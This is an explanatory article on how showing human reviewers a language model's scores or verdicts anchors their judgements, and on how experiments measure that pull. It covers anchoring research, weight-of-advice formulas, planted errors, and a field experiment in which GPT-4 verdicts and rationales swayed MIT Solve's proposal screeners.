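# Anchoring and role separation when human evaluators are shown language model estimates

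## Why a displayed estimate can change a judgement

Some people who score, screen or diagnose for research funders, hospitals and journals now see a language model's output before they give their own answer. The output is meant to help them judge better or faster, but it may also draw their answers towards the model's. Their employer could then mistake an answer influenced by the model for an independent second opinion.

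Suppose a reviewer scores grant proposals from 0 to 100, and her form opens with a model's score of 70. She reads the proposal, thinks it over and enters 61. If the form had not shown a score, she would have entered 52. The 70 is an *estimate*, meaning any score, probability, verdict or recommendation that a model produces about the item under judgement. If the form also prints the model's reasons, those are its *rationale*, which may not describe how the model arrived at 70.

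Whether 61 is a better score than 52 depends on *ground truth*, an independent standard of the right answer. If one exists and the right score is 60, the display has cut the reviewer's error from eight points to one, but it has also made her score partly a copy of the model's. A displayed estimate can therefore make a judgement more accurate and less independent at the same time, so accuracy and independence need to be considered separately.

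### Anchoring

Psychologists have studied shifts like hers since the 1970s. Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among people who got 10 and 45 among people who got 65. Participants had watched the wheel produce the number, so they had no grounds to treat it as evidence, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *Anchoring* is the effect of a displayed value on a later judgement beyond what the value's information warrants.

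Researchers still disagree about why a displayed number changes people's judgements. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for such one-directional adjustment. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, describe two newer accounts and find that the evidence favours neither. Under "selective accessibility", the reviewer briefly entertains the idea that the proposal deserves a 70, which brings to mind strengths that she is still thinking of when she picks her own number. Under "scale distortion", her opinion of the proposal stays the same, and the 70 changes only which number seems to fit that opinion. A funder has some reason to care which account is true, because the reviewer's written comments would lean towards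 the model's estimate under selective accessibility but remain her own under scale distortion.

People who know a field well can still be anchored. In the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous recounts a 1987 experiment in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to appraise a house in Tucson, Arizona, that official appraisers had valued at $135,000. Each agent had twenty minutes in the house and a ten-page packet of details about the property and recent sales nearby. The packets differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 appraised the house at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw $149,900 appraised it at $128,754. A $30,000 difference in the listing price therefore moved the average appraisal by $14,550, a little under half. Most of that movement came between the lowest listing price and the next one up, and average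 appraisals barely differed among the higher listing prices. A later study of agents, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a larger effect, of 67 per cent.

Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. Plous thinks some may have been reluctant to admit using it and many were unaware that it had influenced them. Either way, evaluators' own accounts are poor evidence of whether a displayed number influenced them.

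Anchoring has also replicated in large projects that failed to reproduce other findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) asked 36 separate samples of people four anchoring questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. All four questions produced a significant effect in the expected direction in every sample. The gap between the answers of people given a high number and those given a low one ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a smaller but still large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect stayed large after correction for publication bias.

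Neither result confirms the 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment, however. Klein and colleagues used anchors that experimenters had chosen for being clearly too high or too low, and the meta-analysis found reduced or even null effects for random numbers. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a preregistered test with 316 people. Each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the rolled price was associated with an increase of about two cents in the lowest acceptable price, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that people can ignore a number when they can plainly see that it is meaningless. It does not refute the 1974 experiment, because wine is a familiar product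 and participants were judging what it was worth to them rather than answering a question of fact.

Unlike in that case, the 70 shown to the grant reviewer is plausible, is on the scale she has to use, and comes from a system her employer chose to put in front of her. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) tested a setup closer to hers in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*. Their 246 participants rated quality by moving a slider, with more pay for more accurate ratings, and some saw a suggested rating that they could accept or change. A suggestion at the top of the scale raised ratings, but one at the bottom had no detectable effect. If the same is true of grant reviews, a model that scores too generously would distort reviewers' scores more than one that scores too harshly, though these were lay raters and the suggestions were at the extreme ends of the scale.

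Working conditions probably matter too. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found stronger anchoring when people had other demands on their attention. This seems to apply to reviewers who read thirty proposals in a week.

### Information, anchoring and saved effort

Anchoring is only one explanation for the move from 52 to 61. The model's score may also reflect a strength in the methods section that the reviewer would have missed, and its past scores may have predicted the eventual success of projects fairly well. If so, the reviewer should revise her score upwards after seeing the model's 70, by an amount that depends on how reliable the model is compared with her.

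The score may instead have led her to skip a check. She would normally have checked whether the planned sample was large enough to answer the research question, but with a respectable 70 already on the form, she only skims that page. This is *automation bias*, accepting a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. Anchoring can pull a reviewer's score too close to 70 even when she reads every page carefully, whereas automation bias leads her to miss evidence that 70 is wrong because she doesn't look for it.

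Only the use of information is clearly desirable. A reviewer who uses the estimate as information gives it more weight when the source is better, so on average her scores improve. Anchoring draws her towards an estimate of 70 about as strongly when it is bad as when it is good. Saved effort is harder to judge. Skipping some checks may be reasonable if the model is very reliable and the reviewer's time is scarce. But a funder that pays for human review usually does so to catch the model's mistakes, which the skipped checks could have caught.

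All three routes can end at 61, so researchers cannot tell which one the reviewer took from the final score or from a rise in accuracy. If the model is usually right, people who anchor on its estimate or stop checking because of it will usually become more accurate too. Their weakness shows up only on items where the model is wrong. Researchers therefore have to vary the estimate, for instance by showing different people different numbers for the same item or by including a wrong one.

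Research on courts shows how hard it is to separate information from anchoring. Bystranowski and colleagues explain that the sum an injured plaintiff demands strongly affects the damages jurors award. In a 1996 experiment they cite, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein found that a higher demand raised the award without changing how severe people thought the harm was. A large demand may be a sign of a serious injury, but if people had used it that way, their view of the harm should have changed too. Asking the grant reviewer for her opinion of the sample size and the budget alongside her overall score could provide the same check.

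### Advice from people and advice from machines

An older line of research seems to point the opposite way. In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is how far the person moves towards the adviser's answer, as a share of the distance between their two initial answers. *Seeking advice* reports that the most consistent finding is that people give other people's estimates too little weight, even though averaging the two answers is usually the most successful strategy. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, people moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37 per cent when the description was neutral, and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality.

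Whether people give advice too little weight depends on the benchmark, which partly explains how they can neglect advice and also rely too much on machines. Researchers often use a weight of 50 per cent, but the thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that equal weighting is right only if the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own estimate. It cites an experiment in which the advice came from a random number generator, so any weight was too much.

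The two findings can describe the same person. A reviewer might always move 40 per cent of the way towards the model's estimate. If the model is right about one proposal and she is 20 points off, she closes only eight of those points, and a researcher who studies advice would say that she gave the estimate too little weight. If she is right about the next proposal and the model is 20 points off, she moves eight points away from the correct answer, and a researcher who studies automation would call that *overreliance*, following a machine's estimate when it is wrong. Her habit is the same in both cases, and she has no way to tell good estimates from bad ones. The meta-analysis offers little reassurance that people can do this, because it found that they were moved by the description of the adviser, which stays the same from one item to the next even though the adviser's accuracy varies.

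Order also matters. Participants in advice experiments commit to an answer before they see the advice, so they have their own answer to stick to. The grant reviewer saw the 70 first and never formed her own 52, so the percentages from advice research may understate how far she will move.

### Investigator and decider

One response is *role separation*, which means giving the jobs of investigator and decider to different parties and controlling what passes between them. The *investigator* is the person or model that gathers and organises the evidence on a case. For a grant proposal, that might mean finding related work, checking the budget and listing possible flaws. The *decider* gives the score or verdict that counts.

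One argument for separating the roles of assembling a case and deciding it is that someone who spends a week assembling a case tends to form a view along the way, which then shapes what they look for next and how they read it. By the time they have to decide, they have a conclusion to defend, unlike someone who comes to the file fresh. Most of the evidence on how far this holds in practice comes from courts and forensic laboratories.

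The other argument is statistical. Tversky and Kahneman note that a prediction built on several inputs can be more accurate when the inputs are independent than when they overlap. In the grant proposal example, the true value is 60, the model's estimate is 70, and the reviewer would give 52 on her own. The average of 70 and 52 is 61, because the two errors nearly cancel. If she sees the 70 first and enters 61, her own score is more accurate, but the average of the two scores is 65.5, which is less accurate. The model then has three quarters of the weight in that average, rather than the half the funder believes it has, because the reviewer's score is already an equal mix of the model's estimate and her own.

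More generally, suppose that two judges each have a typical error of 10 points (a standard deviation), and that their errors have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of their average is then 10 × √((1 + *r*)/2). This is about 7.1 points if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but about 9.5 if *r* is 0.8, so the second judge barely improves accuracy. Mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same items are called *correlated errors*, and showing the judges the same estimate readily produces them. They are also hard for an outsider to notice. Tversky and Kahneman observe that overlapping inputs raise people's confidence even as they lower accuracy, and a funder looking at scores of 61 and 70 will probably feel surer than one looking at 52 and 70.

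Giving the estimate and the judgement to two different people does not by itself prevent anchoring. In a criminal court, the prosecutor presents the case and the judge decides it, but the prosecutor also demands a sentence. *Blind or Biased* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments in which practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of thirteen years of experience, read a shoplifting case and a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. The instructions said the demand was a random number, but participants still gave higher sentences after the higher demand. In a follow-up, junior lawyers did the same even though they had set the demand themselves by rolling dice, which were secretly loaded.

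These results seem at odds with the wine experiment, where dice had no effect. One possible reason is that most people have some idea of what a bottle of wine is worth to them, while a case file doesn't include the number of months a theft deserves. Publication bias may also contribute. Bystranowski and colleagues found some evidence of it in their meta-analysis of 29 legal studies. They estimated an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group. A real prosecutor's demand, unlike a roll of the dice, can also contain information about the case.

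That last point makes it difficult to decide what information should pass between the two roles. A funder could give its reviewer the evidence the model gathered but withhold the model's score of 70, so that her score would be her own. But if the 70 reflected something missing from the evidence file, she would have to judge without that information, and the funder could recover it only by combining the two scores after she had entered hers.

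## How experiments measure the pull of an estimate

A funder deciding whether to show reviewers the model's score needs to know how the score affects them, and it can't learn this from its past reviews. Reviewers whose scores are close to the model's may have copied it, or they and the model may have recognised the same good proposals. Researchers tell these explanations apart by controlling what people see and when. They mostly use five designs, often two or more in the same study.

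### Showing or hiding the estimate at random

In the simplest design, each proposal is randomly assigned a review form that either shows or hides the model's score. The two groups of proposals are then alike on average, so a difference in reviewers' answers that is too large to be luck must come from showing the score. The same reasoning applies to the time reviewers spend and, where ground truth exists, to their accuracy. The funder can use these results to decide whether to show reviewers the score.

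Comparing reviewers' average scores with and without the model's estimates can miss the effect of those estimates. Suppose a reviewer working alone would give two proposals 52 and 80, and the model gives them 70 and 62. If she moves halfway to the model's score both times, she enters 61 and 71. Her average is still 66, even though seeing the estimates changed both scores. Researchers therefore need to check how far reviewers' scores are from the model's, both when reviewers see the estimates and when they don't.

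The design measures the combined effect of information, anchoring and saved effort, but can't separate them. It also can't identify which individual scores changed, because a reviewer can score a proposal for the first time only once, either with the model's score or without it. Reviewers who see the model's score on some proposals may also apply its standards to the rest, which would make the effect of showing the score look smaller than it is. Assigning each reviewer to a single condition avoids that problem but requires many more reviewers, because some people score more generously than others.

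### A first answer, then the estimate, then a final answer

Experiments on advice follow each person's movement on each item. From the reviewer's scores before and after she sees the model's estimate, the researcher calculates

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

A reviewer who starts at 40, sees a model's estimate of 70 and ends at 55 has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. For verdicts such as "fund" or "reject", researchers can use the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's.

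A reviewer who moves towards the estimate may not have been influenced by it. She may have reread the proposal and raised her score because she found a strength she had missed. A control group that answers twice with no estimate in between shows how much people change their minds anyway.

A weight of zero also doesn't necessarily mean that the advice had no effect. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, asked 27 students to estimate 60 airline distances between European capitals. The computer made up the adviser's answers by raising or lowering each student's first answer by 5 to 75 per cent. When the advice was closest to their first answer, students kept that answer about 80 per cent of the time, which gives a weight of zero. But close advice also made them more confident. A reviewer who gives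 a score of 68, sees an estimate of 70 and stays at 68 may likewise have become more confident in her score.

The formula can give extreme or undefined weights when the first answer is close to the advice. If the same reviewer had gone from 68 to 72, her weight would be 2, and if her first answer had been 70, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers often count values above 1 as 1 and negative values as 0, as Schultze and colleagues did. Such values are rare, but replacing the negative ones with 0 hides people who moved away from the advice and raises the average.

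The method of averaging also affects the result. Suppose a reviewer moves 8 points toward the model's estimate when it is 10 points from hers, and 10 points when it is 50 away. Her two weights (movement divided by gap) are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. A least-squares line through the origin, fitted to the same two movements, has a slope of only 0.22 because the larger gap has more influence on the fit. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, reports an average weight of 0.38 for advice from an "enterprise AI" and cautions that its pooled regression weights give more influence to rounds with larger gaps. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) recommend replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates the weights and lets them differ between people.

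### How much weight the model deserves

A weight of 0.5 is not in itself a sign of bias, and it may even be too low. Suppose that the reviewer's own scores miss the truth with a standard deviation of σh, and the model's with a standard deviation of σm. Suppose also that neither is systematically too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If she gives the model a weight of *w*, the variance of her final error is (1 − *w*)²σh² + *w*²σm², which is smallest when

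*w* = σh² / (σh² + σm²).

If a reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model's have one of 10, the best weight for the model's estimate is 400/500, or 0.8. A reviewer who always moves halfway toward that estimate therefore uses it too little. Her typical error is 11.2 points, compared with 8.9 at the best weight and 10 if she had copied the model.

People don't know these numbers. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same formula and examines what happens when judges misjudge how good they are compared with their adviser. If the reviewer thinks the model's error variance, relative to her own, is three times its true value, the formula gives her a weight of 0.57, and her typical error is 10.3. She is using the advice sensibly given a mistaken belief about herself, so telling her the model's track record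 might help her more than warning her about anchoring.

An average weight may also match few of the individual decisions that produced it. Bednarik and Schultze cite experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. In close to half of cases, people either kept their own answer or fully adopted the adviser's, and in about a fifth they averaged the two.

The errors of a reviewer and a model are rarely unrelated in practice, since both read the same proposal and fluent writing may impress both. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the best weight on the model becomes

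*w* = (σh² − *r*σhσm) / (σh² + σm² − 2*r*σhσm).

With the same errors of 20 and 10, this gives 0.89 when *r* is 0.3 and exactly 1 when *r* is 0.5, at which point her score adds nothing to the model's. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), a physics paper, states the general rule that the less precise measurement gets no weight once the correlation equals the smaller error divided by the larger. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that averaging two forecasts stops helping at the same threshold.

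Above the threshold, the less precise source gets a negative weight. *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) explains that the best combined value then lies outside the interval between the two estimates. If *r* were 0.7, a reviewer's 52 and a model's 70 would combine to about 73, because whatever misled the reviewer probably misled the model in the same direction, but by less. A sensible funder would not score proposals this way, because the result depends heavily on knowing *r*. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research, reports that methods that ignore correlations have done better than those that try to account for them, because correlations are hard to estimate. A claim that reviewers gave a model "too little" weight is therefore only as reliable as the researcher's estimates of both error sizes and the correlation.

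### High and low values assigned at random

Researchers test the effect of the number itself by showing different people different numbers for the same item. Suppose reviewers who see an 80 give a proposal 62 on average, and reviewers who see a 40 give it 50. The *anchoring index* is the difference between the mean answers divided by the difference between the displayed values, here 12/40, or 0.3. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means answers moved as far as the number did. The Tucson estate agents had an index of 0.49.

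Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the method in 1995. They first had a calibration group answer each question without seeing a number, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors. This made the anchors equally extreme across questions and let the researchers pool the results. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) applies the anchoring index to language models. It calculates the index from medians and gives a usual range of about 0.4 to 0.6 for people.

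If every reviewer moves the same share of the way from her own opinion to the displayed number, the index equals the weight of advice. It doesn't require a first answer, so it suits forms that show the score from the start. But it describes a group, since each person sees only one of the values, and it can hide that one value affects reviewers more than the other. Suppose a third group sees no number and gives the proposal 50. Then the displayed 40 had no effect, while the 80 moved reviewers 12 of the 30 points towards it. Without the third group, the researcher would have reported 0.3 and missed this difference.

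The index can include reasonable adjustment as well as bias. Chance picked the numbers, so they contain no information about the proposal, but the reviewers don't know that. If they believe that the 80 comes from an accurate model, they are right to move towards it. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, raises this problem and argues that anchoring is better seen as a heuristic that can backfire. Someone pricing a four-bedroom house can reasonably start from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for.

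Researchers can measure anchoring in the strict sense more closely by varying what they tell people about the source of the estimate. If the index barely falls when the description changes from "an accurate model" to "a random number", the information people see in the estimate can't explain much of the index. Researchers can also randomise the model's whole opinion, including its reasons, instead of a single number. Every version of the experiment requires showing some people a value the researchers know to be arbitrary, so a funder would have to use old or invented applications instead of live ones.

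### Swapping the order

Some employers will show the estimate whatever the research finds, and only want to know when to show it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) compared two points at which to show an AI's assessment to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Some saw the assessment with the X-ray. Others had to record a provisional diagnosis first, and could revise it after seeing the assessment. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised when it contradicted them. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, seeing its assessment at the start improved their diagnoses only marginally, because they also followed its mistakes. The radiologists showed little sign of anchoring on critical or life-threatening findings.

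That result fits the idea that people lean more on a number they see first, but advice research complicates it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders in five studies. When the advice was close to the middle of what people would say on their own, those who saw it first gave fewer answers near it than those who answered first. They seem to have taken it as a starting point and adjusted away. When the advice was bad, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who answered first were less influenced by it and more accurate overall, though both orders beat having no advice. Showing an estimate first could therefore weaken its pull in a study that displays only sensible estimates and strengthen it in a study full of bad ones.

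Swapping the order also changes two things at once, because a reviewer who answers first has both formed her own view and put it on record. If she then sticks to 52, she may have good reasons for it, or she may just dislike changing a recorded answer. The advice design has the same problem, because asking for a first answer may alter the final one. Yaniv (2012) suggests that people with no opinion of their own look for the middle of all the opinions they are given, so giving a first answer may change how people combine advice as well as where they start.

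To check whether giving a first answer changes the pull of an estimate, a researcher can add a group that sees the estimate without giving a first answer, and compare final answers. Another group could study the proposal for ten minutes before seeing the estimate, but record nothing. If that group's final answers resemble those of the people who recorded a score, the effect comes from forming a view. If they don't, commitment to the recorded score probably explains some of the difference.

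### Planted errors

A funder that keeps human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes will want to know how many the reviewers catch. Waiting for real mistakes is slow, so researchers insert wrong outputs and count how many people follow them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had a simulated AI err on six of 24 questions about the fat content of meals, while a comparison group answered without AI.

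A comparison group of reviewers who work alone is important because a reviewer who passes a flawed budget after the model has approved it might have missed the flaw anyway. If 30 per cent of reviewers miss the flaw alone and 50 per cent miss it when the form displays the model's approval, the display accounts for 20 percentage points. Without the comparison group, a researcher might attribute all 50 points to the display.

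Experiments need to measure how an estimate changes people's answers, because asking people how much they trust the AI can give a misleading result. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants caught more errors when the AI explained itself with pictures of similar meals, but they said they trusted it more when it listed ingredients.

Experiments can plant errors more often than is realistic. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), describes a lending experiment in which four of 12 recommendations were wrong, after a practice round in which one in three was wrong. Errors this frequent give participants reason to stay alert, whereas a reviewer whose model errs once in fifty proposals may stop checking. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) offers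 some evidence that early mistakes don't affect people strongly. Its participants corrected AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data, and the accuracy of the first three tables had little effect on how they handled the next seven. But a short run of mistakes is weak evidence of how people would behave after months with a reliable model.

The overall effect of showing reviewers a model's estimates depends on how often the model is wrong, even if people behave the same way at any error rate. Suppose seeing the estimates raises reviewers' accuracy by 10 percentage points on items where the model is right and lowers it by 30 points where it is wrong. If a quarter of the estimates are wrong, as in many experiments, the two effects cancel and overall accuracy doesn't change. If one in twenty is wrong, accuracy rises by 8 points. Readers can redo this calculation for their own model only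 if the study reports the two effects separately.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Employers often know the share of cases in which staff agreed with the model, but Jakubik and colleagues show that this is a poor measure of how well staff decided. The AI gets eight of their 12 loan applications right. A participant who followed those eight recommendations and overrode the four wrong ones would make 12 correct decisions. A participant who followed all four wrong recommendations and overrode four correct ones would make only four. Both would have followed eight of the 12 recommendations, an agreement rate of 67 per cent.

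People can also agree with a model without seeing its output. In a trial on bail decisions, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024) found that judges agreed with an algorithm's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when it was hidden, and that showing it added 5.6 percentage points. Agreement is especially easy to reach when one answer is nearly always right. In the X-ray study, only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, and every answer on the form was initially set to "no". A radiologist who changed none of the answers would have been right 93 per cent of the time, and would have agreed with the AI wherever it also found nothing.

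Experiments can distinguish better judgment from greater reliance by reporting how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 75 per cent of the time, and reviewers follow 80 per cent of its correct verdicts and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. After a redesign of the form, they follow 90 and 60 per cent. If each verdict is a simple yes or no, their accuracy has risen from 72.5 to 77.5 per cent, but only because they follow the model more often, not because they are better at telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this kind of pattern in a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Different ways of presenting its advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from flawed advice.

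Separating the model's correct answers from its errors also helps when comparing people. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants with a more negative view of AI changed more correct entries by mistake, while those with a more favourable view left more errors uncorrected. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but this might have reversed if the model had made fewer errors. For numerical scores, a researcher can calculate the weight of advice separately for items where the estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first answer and items where it was further away.

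### Working without ground truth

There is no independent standard for the score a grant proposal deserves. Researchers can still measure an estimate's influence, because neither the anchoring index nor a comparison of scores with and without the display requires a correct score. They can also measure some loss of independence. If scores vary less among reviewers who saw the estimate than among those who didn't, the reviewers' judgments have become less independent, whether or not they have become more accurate.

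Accuracy is difficult to measure. Planted errors help a little, because a researcher who changes a budget so that it no longer adds up knows the right answer to that question, though not the right overall score. A panel of experts can supply only a rough standard. In the X-ray study, Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, and those radiologists agreed only weakly, partly because the study deliberately included difficult images. The panel must also work without the model. Otherwise its verdicts may also move towards the estimate, which would make reviewers who copy the model look accurate.

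A funder that waits to see which projects succeed will see results only for those it funded. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that if a study of yes-or-no decisions randomizes whether evaluators see the estimate, it can still recover the difference in error rates with and without the estimate, though not either rate on its own.

### Repeated judgements and small samples

Experiments of this kind can look much larger than they are. The X-ray study collected up to 25,080 yes-or-no answers, but it assigned each radiologist to only one order, so the sample size for comparing the orders is 19 people. One unusually stubborn radiologist could have skewed up to 1,320 answers.

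Suppose that 20 reviewers score 50 proposals each, and that a fifth of the variation in scores comes from differences in how generous the reviewers are. If each reviewer is assigned to one condition, the 1,000 scores contain about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or 93, independent ones. A test that treats all 1,000 as independent will too often find effects that aren't there. Schultze and colleagues handled this with a multilevel model, which lets both the average answer and the effect of the advice differ from person to person. Variation between proposals needs similar care, because a result from 50 answers about one unusual proposal may not hold for others.

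Small studies can also miss real effects. Suppose 20 reviewers see the model's score and 20 don't, each scores one proposal, and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the average is 2 points higher in the group that saw the score, the difference is not significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −8 to 12. The display might do nothing, or it might raise scores by ten points. The study would need about 140 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial, detected no anchoring of reviewers on their own earlier scores, but how much anchoring that result rules out depends on the width of its confidence interval.

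## Innovation screeners shown a model's verdict, with and without its reasons

Reviewers who see a model's estimate often see its reasons too. Those reasons might help them notice that the estimate is wrong, or only make a wrong estimate more convincing. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment on this question with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social entrepreneurs. MIT Solve received over 2,200 applications to its 2024 challenges. Its staff usually reject about half before outside judges read the rest, and the experiment studied that first screening.

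### The proposals, the rubric and the three conditions

MIT Solve's screeners ask five questions about each proposal and reject it at the first "no". Lane and colleagues call three of the questions objective: whether the product has reached the prototype stage, whether it addresses the challenge, and whether it depends on technology. The other two are subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on. Lane and colleagues drew this division from interviews with MIT Solve's staff and screeners. It is rough, since whether an applicant left questions blank is a matter of fact, while deciding whether a product "addresses" health equity takes some judgement.

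The researchers picked 48 of the 531 proposals in a health equity challenge at random and had OpenAI's GPT-4 assess them. For each criterion, GPT-4 received one passing and one failing example from the year before, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave a probability that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers counted a proposal as a pass only if it scored at least 75 per cent on every criterion, because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the proposals. GPT-4 passed 20 proposals (42 per cent) and rejected 28, 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones. It was stricter than the human screeners, who passed 68 per cent when they worked without its verdicts.

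Of the 228 screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, whom the researchers call experts. The other 156 were mostly business undergraduates. Each person worked in two of three conditions, in random order, and screened 5 to 15 randomly drawn proposals in each. In the control condition they saw no verdict. In the second they saw whether GPT-4 had passed or failed the proposal on each criterion, and in the third they also saw a rationale of around 200 words per criterion. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal. Screeners could also open an AI-written summary of the proposal, apparently in all three conditions, so those in the control condition could still get some help from AI.

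### How far the verdicts and rationales moved people

Screeners passed 68 per cent of proposals in the control condition, 62 per cent with a bare verdict and 57 per cent with a verdict and rationale. Screeners were randomly assigned, so the displays probably caused the drop. The extra effect of the rationale is less certain, because it falls from 5 percentage points in the simplest comparison to 3 after adjustment for differences between proposals and between screeners, and the estimate for each AI condition has a standard error of about 2 points.

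The effect on agreement with the model was larger. It rose from 54 per cent in the control condition to 73 per cent with a bare verdict and 75 per cent with a rationale. These averages combine three quite different patterns:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Proposals | Agreement without a verdict | With a bare verdict | With a verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
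| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, where it raised agreement by about 12 points more than the bare verdict did. This fits the idea that a well-written argument has most influence when there are few facts to check it against. A ceiling effect could also explain part of the pattern, because the bare verdict had already brought agreement on objective failures to 82 per cent, leaving little room for a rationale to raise it. Since the researchers could not randomise which proposals failed on which grounds, the 17 proposals may also have differed from the other 11 in ways unrelated to subjectivity.

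*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that the model influenced screeners most when it recommended rejection. This is true in percentage points. Agreement with rejections rose from 38 per cent to 60 with a bare verdict and to 65 with a rationale, while agreement with passes rose by only 10 points. But screeners already agreed with most of the passes, so that agreement could not rise as much. GPT-4's pass verdicts removed about 47 per cent of the disagreement seen without them, while its rejections removed about 35 per cent without reasons and 44 per cent with them. By this measure, screeners were no readier to follow a rejection than a pass. GPT-4 still made them harsher overall, mainly because it rejected many proposals that they would have passed. A more lenient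 model might well have made them more generous.

By the same calculation, GPT-4's bare verdicts removed 56 per cent of the disagreement over objective failures but only 27 per cent over subjective ones, so screeners seem to have given its opinions less weight than its factual claims. With rationales, the figures were 48 and 42 per cent, so the rationales may have removed most of that discount. Lane and colleagues (2025) attribute the extra agreement to the rationales being persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that the assessments were correct, because the same model wrote all five for each proposal and could have misread it the same way every time.

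### Experts and non-experts

Experts were influenced about as much as non-experts. A bare verdict lowered the experts' pass rate by 5 percentage points and the non-experts' by 8, and a verdict with a rationale lowered the experts' by 12 and the non-experts' by 11. Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant, though the study could have missed a real difference of several points. The exception was when GPT-4 recommended a pass and gave its reasons, which made non-experts about 16 points more likely to pass the proposal and experts only 3.

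Other research disagrees about whether expertise protects people. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) report an experiment with 290 people in which seeing recommendations reduced the evidence they required before reaching a judgement, for experts as much as for novices. But in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) describes research on skin cancer in which non-experts deferred to wrong AI advice while clinicians were more likely to catch it. This may be because clinicians can tell from the skin lesion itself that the advice is wrong. MIT Solve's experts knew its screening process, but they may not have known enough about, say, maternal health in rural clinics to notice a bad argument about it.

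### What the mouse clicks show

If rationales make screeners stop checking, the screeners should behave differently on the page. Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks for 1,959 of the 3,002 decisions and concluded that screeners who engaged more with a proposal were more likely to override GPT-4's objective rejections, especially when they had a rationale to examine.

Their regression shows only that the gap between the rationale and control conditions was smaller among screeners who clicked more. In the control condition, screeners with about 2.7 times as many clicks had a pass rate 39 points lower on these proposals. With a rationale, the difference was 11 points. Heavy clickers who saw a rationale were therefore no more likely to override the model than light clickers who saw one.

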